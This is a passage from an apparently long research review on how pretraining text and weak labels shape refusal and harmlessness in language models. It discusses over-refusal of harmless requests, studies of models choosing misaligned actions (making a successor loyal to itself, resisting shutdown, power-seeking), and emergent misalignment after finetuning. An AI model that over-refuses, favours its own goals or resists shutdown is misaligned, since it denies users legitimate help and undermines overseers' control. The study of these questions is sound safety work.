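The case is strong for harmless requests, which the models usually represented as harmless and refused anyway. The case is weaker for harmful requests, because the detector classified little more than half of those that Llama 3 and Qwen2 had accepted as harmful. In the remaining cases, the model may not have represented the request as harmful, or the detector may have been too crude to pick up that representation.

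Zhao and colleagues also found that when further training made a model accept harmful requests, its representation of their harmfulness hardly changed. The ease of undoing safety training is therefore poor evidence that harm-avoidance norms are scarce in the text models learn from.

The separation weakens the scarcity view's argument that models would lack a concept of harm because refusals are rare in human text, since a model could learn the concept without learning to refuse. It helps the abundance argument because norm text could make harm easier to recognise even if it contains no refusals, but more norm text wouldn't necessarily produce more refusals. The middle position fits best because it predicts that representing harm is separate from what makes a particular speaker decline, and the refusal signal appears just where that speaker takes over. The harmfulness directions also differed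 more between kinds of risk than the refusal directions did, as one would expect if a single character were applying many norms.

However, all three models had already had assistant training, which may have created the separation. The studies of base models suggest that later training changes refusal more than it changes moral or factual representations, but none of them repeats this experiment on a base model.

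Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations in Olmo 3's chat model between 42 matched pairs of requests. The results suggested that refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm, whereas moral judgement uses much broader moral information. A base model may therefore learn a great deal about consent, confidentiality and negligence that does not affect whether the finished assistant refuses. Llama's refusals, however, seemed to use the broader information as well.

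### A few hundred demonstrations

Training a model to refuse should take few examples if pretraining has already supplied the knowledge of harm and only the refusals are missing. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that adding a few hundred demonstrations of safe replies to ordinary instruction data made models such as LLaMA substantially safer, without noticeably reducing their general abilities. The demonstrations made up about 3% of the training mix.

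A few hundred examples can't cover everything that makes poisoning, fraud or stalking harmful, so a model that generalises from them must use what it learned in pretraining. But with too much safety data, the models in this study began to refuse harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones, so they had probably learned partly from the wording of the examples.

Over-refusal has causes besides the wording of the demonstrations. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), it was rare early in safety training and grew as the models became safer, even with a method that used no examples of refusals. The chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied mostly represented wrongly refused requests as harmless, so over-refusal doesn't always come from mistaking a request for a harmful one. Training had tied these models' refusals partly to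 something other than harmfulness.

Assistant training can also teach a model to comply. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the official chat version of Mistral 7B complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. It therefore refused at most about 30%, a smaller share than Olmo 3's base model refused, although the prompts were different. Assistants vary in how cautious they are, and a developer who mostly rewards helpful answers may end up with a model that refuses less than its base model did.

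## Whether norm text makes harmlessness easier to teach with weak labels

A few hundred good demonstrations can teach a model to refuse, but developers whose supervisors make mistakes won't always have good ones. Weak-to-strong generalization could overcome this problem if the model already represents the concept being labeled. The three positions therefore imply different results from training a strong model on faulty labels for harm.

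### What each position predicts

| Position | Weak labels for which requests are harmful | Weak labels for how the model itself should reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness is scarce in human text | Low PGR | Low PGR |
| Harm-avoidance norms are abundant | High PGR | High PGR, after a little training in the assistant role |
| Only the refusing assistant is scarce | High PGR | Lower PGR |

None of the positions implies a particular PGR for harm, so a measured value means little without PGRs for other concepts in the same two models.

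A high PGR also wouldn't show that norm text was responsible, because a model can learn about harm from crime reports, novels or abusive text. Researchers have to change the pretraining text to find out what norm text contributes. Two teams have done so, but they trained their models on ordinary labels rather than weak ones.

### Small models and weak labels for safety

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, worked with OpenAI models from 2018 and 2019. To test harm recognition, they trained models to tell 6,421 unsafe prompts from 5,047 safe ones. GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium, a student about three times its size. To test toxicity, they used GPT-1 and GPT-2 and scored the models' continuations of web sentences on a scale from 0 to 1.

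| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting unsafe prompts (accuracy) | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| The same, with several supervisors voting on each label | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of continuations (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

The last PGR is (0.259 − 0.222) / (0.259 − 0.200), or 0.63. Ye and colleagues report 0.373 instead, which is the share of the gap that the student did not close. Voting made the student slightly more accurate, but it also improved the supervisor, so the student's PGR fell.

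These numbers seem to contradict the middle position, since weak supervision recovered more of the gap in what the model wrote than in what it recognised. But the writing task was to continue a sentence politely, which is very different from declining a request. The researchers also chose training text with low toxicity scores, so a student model could improve by imitating mild prose without learning who might be hurt.

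The recognition test also has a problem, because a model could partly sort its prompts by style. The public collections held too few safe prompts, so the researchers had ChatGPT write some. A classifier that only counts words can partly sort similar collections this way.

Reward models don't classify requests but compare replies. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with CAI-Harmless, a dataset that pairs a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt. They used GPT-2 models and Pythia models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model gives both replies a score, and the probability that it picks reply A over reply B is

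P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With scores of 2 and 1, for instance, the model picks A with probability 0.73. The supervisor labelled 4,000 pairs this way, and the student learned from those labels.

For any given student, accuracy rose with the size of the supervisor. This fits all three positions, since a student that only copied its labels would also do better with a better supervisor. The accompanying theory shows that a student's error can be lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times √*d*, where *d* measures how much their predictions differ. So if pretraining has made harm salient, the clearest evidence should be in the pairs on which student and supervisor disagree, and the student should usually be right about those.

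Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, studied properties that people often group with safety, using Pythia models with 14 or 70 million parameters to supervise models with 410 million or 1 billion. The results differed by property:

- Robustness, meaning accuracy on texts that somebody has restyled or tampered with, often improved from supervisor to student even without special measures.
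- Fairness was the gap between how often a model predicted a high income for men and for women. The student beat its supervisor only when the researchers added a fairness penalty to the training of both.
- Privacy never improved. When the researchers gave the models the start of an email from the training data, the student reproduced 26% of what followed and the supervisor 14%, even with privacy protection in both.

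None of these is harm recognition or refusal. Privacy here means not memorising emails, and a model won't memorise fewer of them because it has read about confidentiality. The fairness result may be more relevant, since fairness in this sense is a property of many predictions together, so no single label can convey it. An assistant's harmlessness may be partly like that, since it takes many replies to show whether the assistant is, for example, too suspicious of questions about medicines.

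### A test with seven billion parameters

All these models are tiny by current standards, and a failure in one of them provides little evidence about large models, because a small model may never have formed much of a concept of harm. A success is more informative, but the student is at most about 70 times larger than its supervisor, and the gap between a person and a superhuman system may be different in kind. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) uses "weak supervision" in another sense, since its automated evaluators are several times larger than the models they train.

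The largest test on harmlessness is in the 2026 paper by Yao and colleagues that also contains the mathematical model with λ and ρ. The students were pretraining snapshots of Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, and the supervisors were models of about 1 billion parameters from the same families. The students judged which of two replies was more harmless or, in a separate test, more helpful. On both tasks, only students from later snapshots beat their supervisors, and accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated.

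Pythia's training text predates ChatGPT, but training on faulty labels could still make the model better than its supervisor at picking the more harmless reply. This counts against the strongest version of the view that harm-avoidance norms are scarce in training text, at least for judging replies rather than writing them.

Yao and colleagues also compared each student's accuracy with that of a linear probe trained on correct labels. Over the first 50 snapshots, probe accuracy accounted for 90% of the variation in harmlessness results for Pythia and 56% for OLMo, while the models' general prediction error accounted for only 26% and 35%, respectively. This suggests that how clearly a model represents the task predicts weak-to-strong success better than its overall quality does.

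But the link is partly built into the method. The researchers describe the student as a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, which makes it a probe trained on weak labels. We should expect its accuracy to follow that of a probe trained on correct labels. The choice of snapshots also matters. Pythia's developers saved 11 of those 50 snapshots within the first 512 of 143,000 training steps, when the model had learned almost nothing. Because such early snapshots do badly on every task, including them can produce a strong correlation.

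### What pretraining leaves for the labels to do

The main theorem in the same paper explains how a student might outdo its supervisor. It concerns the squared distance between the student and the right answer. Apart from a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, the expected distance is at most

*a* · *D*₀ + (1 − *a*) · *D*∞

Here *D*₀ is the greatest distance at which a suitably pretrained student can start, *D*∞ is an error floor, and *a* falls from 1 during training. The limit therefore moves from *D*₀ towards *D*∞. Part of the floor comes from the supervisor's bias and is proportional to its square, so halving the bias removes three-quarters of that part.

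The result also depends on how accurate the student is at the start. In one simulation, the supervisor had a correlation of 0.5 with the right answer. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook it, while students that started at 0.7 or above ended up well ahead. However, those students were already ahead of the supervisor before training on any labels, so much of what looks like learning from a weak supervisor may be knowledge the student already had.

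In this model, pretraining finds a line but not which end of it is good. The researchers pick whichever end fits the weak labels better. Applied to harm, this would mean the corpus supplies the contrast between harmful and harmless conduct, and the labels only have to indicate which to aim for. Even poor labels can do that if they are right more often than wrong. Consistently wrong labels would steer the student to the harmful end just as efficiently.

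### Rewriting harmful web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, researchers changed the corpus itself. They scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 so that the text explained what was wrong. In one example, a caption to a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a mother tells her child why people did such things. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and is refused, with a reason. They then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles, which they call moral education.

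Researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures, then gave them all much the same assistant training, including examples of refusals. They then finetuned the models on school maths problems, which tends to make models refuse less often, and counted how many harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
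| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags as well | about 8% |

The rewritten pages and the moral education are the closest to norm text. The rewritten pages account for 5.2 points of the improvement over ordinary web text and the moral education for 5.1, about 10 in all. The refusal dialogues account for 8.5 points and the tags for about 12. The researchers call moral education the largest gain, but the refusal dialogues contributed more according to their figures.

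Even this division is uncertain, because each mixture added one ingredient to the previous mixture, so no model was trained on moral education without refusals. The moral education articles also came from the refusal dialogues, so they may have worked partly by repeating them. A cleaner comparison would add refusals to one corpus and the same amount of advice columns, safety warnings and professional codes to another.

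The tags are special tokens that the researchers scattered only through harmful passages, a method close to the "good" and "bad" markers that Anwar and colleagues describe. When the researchers introduced tags only in later finetuning, about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded after the maths problems. A consistent marker seen throughout pretraining apparently works much better, which suggests that norm text on the web is less effective partly because it appears so irregularly alongside the harm it condemns. The tags can also steer a model away from harmful continuations while it writes, which ordinary norm text cannot do.

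Training on only the safest pages made the models worse, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that including some 4chan text in training made toxicity easier to remove.

None of this shows directly that norm text makes harmlessness easier to teach. After assistant training and before the maths problems, nearly all attacks failed, whatever text the model was pretrained on. Good labels taught refusal about equally well in each case, and the pretraining text affected how long the refusals lasted. The pretraining text may also affect how well a model learns from bad labels, since a model that already tends to produce harmless text needs less correction. Before assistant training, the safety-pretrained model completed 11% of harmful prompts and the standard one 44%. Testing whether this helps with bad labels would require repeating the experiment with them.

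### Text about how AI behaves

If the middle position is right, describing the assistant should help more than stating further norms. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on a different corpus of about 550 billion tokens. The first corpus was ordinary web text, and the second was the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with the systems behaving well in one corpus and badly in the other.

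They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The article questions had matching synthetic documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question, but the textbook questions did not.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
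|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

All four models were trained on a lot of human norm text, yet they differed greatly in what they predicted an AI assistant would do. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI also did well on the textbook questions, so it hadn't just memorised answers. This is good evidence for the middle position's claim that text about a particular role can determine how a model behaves in that role.

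Random choice would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text did hardly better than chance on the article questions. The extra documents about bad behaviour brought the figure to about 50% but did not make the model reliably bad. Small models may not have learned a consistent pattern for what an AI assistant does in such situations.

The model trained on little text about AI had the least information about AI assistants but still chose better than the model trained on ordinary text, which is harder to explain by a missing role. Perhaps the model defaulted to what a conscientious person would do, which human text describes at length. If so, norms do carry over to an unfamiliar speaker when stories about rogue machines don't interfere. That would support the abundance argument, although the filter changed about 9% of the pretraining corpus and may have had other effects.

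The synthetic documents also combine the role with the norms, since they describe what an AI did and explain why it avoided the alternative. Tice and colleagues could test whether the role or the reasons mattered more by replacing the AI in each document with a human engineer or civil servant. If the model still made equally good choices when acting as an AI assistant, the reasons would account for most of the effect.

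The questions cover dangers such as deception, power-seeking and resisting shutdown. People have fewer everyday rules against them than against burglary or insults, so a little extra text might have a bigger effect on these dangers than on harms that people have warned each other about for centuries.

All four models then received identical assistant training on over two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The effects of pretraining lasted, but assistant training added little to the better model, which had started at 9%.

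The model trained on text about badly behaved AI is better evidence on whether text can make good behaviour easier to teach. It behaved slightly worse than the ordinary model before later training and better afterwards, though still not as well as the model trained on text about good behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan result, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. They also found that other ways of adding such text caused lasting harm, so the benefit depends on the method.

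### Learning the good–bad concept backwards

In experiments published in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained existing AI assistants to write insecure code, and the assistants also began behaving harmfully in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples never mention the wider harm, so the assistants must have learned it elsewhere.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, repeated the experiment on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained some models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and others on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. They then scored replies to 320 provocative prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 1. The original models averaged 0.07, those trained on insecure code 0.39 and those trained on wrong answers 0.71.

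The researchers sampled ten replies to every prompt and kept the most harmful, so these scores describe each model at its worst. A model that gives a harmful reply 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of giving at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. But the researchers tested the original models the same way, so the increase is real.

An assistant that gives wrong trivia answers might be ignorant, careless, joking or malicious, and only malice gives it a reason to insult people or offer dangerous advice. As an invented example, suppose a model assigns odds of 99 to 1 that its assistant means well, and a malicious assistant is five times as likely as a well-meaning one to give a wrong answer. Three wrong answers multiply the odds of malice by 125, so the assistant is now more likely to be malicious than well-meaning, at 125 to 99. Ignorance would explain the answers just as well,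 but a model that can give the right ones would perhaps assign it a lower probability.

The models' large shift towards malice suggests that good and bad form a prominent contrast in them, which a little training can shift. Their descriptions of themselves also changed. They were asked about six pairs of traits, including whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest, and harmless or harmful. On a scale where 1 is the bad end, their average rose from 0.04 to 0.53, with significant shifts on all six pairs. If the models had learned only to give false answers, honesty should have changed much more than the other traits. The results were less clear for insecure code, after which the models chose harmful intentions only 19% of the time, compared with 92% after wrong trivia.

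In the terms of Yao and colleagues' theory, a few labels can bring out a salient concept, but they can just as easily bring out its reverse. This is a practical worry with weak supervisors, because someone who can't spot a security hole may approve the code that contains it. If enough approved examples share such a flaw, the student could learn harmful behavior that extends beyond programming. Salience therefore doesn't make every kind of faulty label safer to use.

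The experiment is weaker evidence about what human text contains, because the "base model" in Vaugrante and colleagues' paper is the original GPT-4.1 chat model. Developers train chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless at the same time, and this training could itself link these traits, so that a model that stops being honest also stops being harmless. Pretraining may well have supplied the contrast, as the probes for moral concepts in base models suggest, but finding out how much of it came from pretraining would require repeating the finetuning on true base models.

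The researchers also tried to reverse the effect by training the misaligned models on correct answers to the same trivia questions. In the largest model, harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, a remarkable drop for 800 examples that don't mention harm. This seems to fit the abundance argument, which predicts that harmlessness can be elicited with little training data. But the model may have retained some of its original assistant training, in which case the correct answers restored earlier behavior instead of drawing on norms in the text it had learned from. The two smaller models recovered less, and harmfulness still averaged 0.43 across trivia models of all sizes after the correction.
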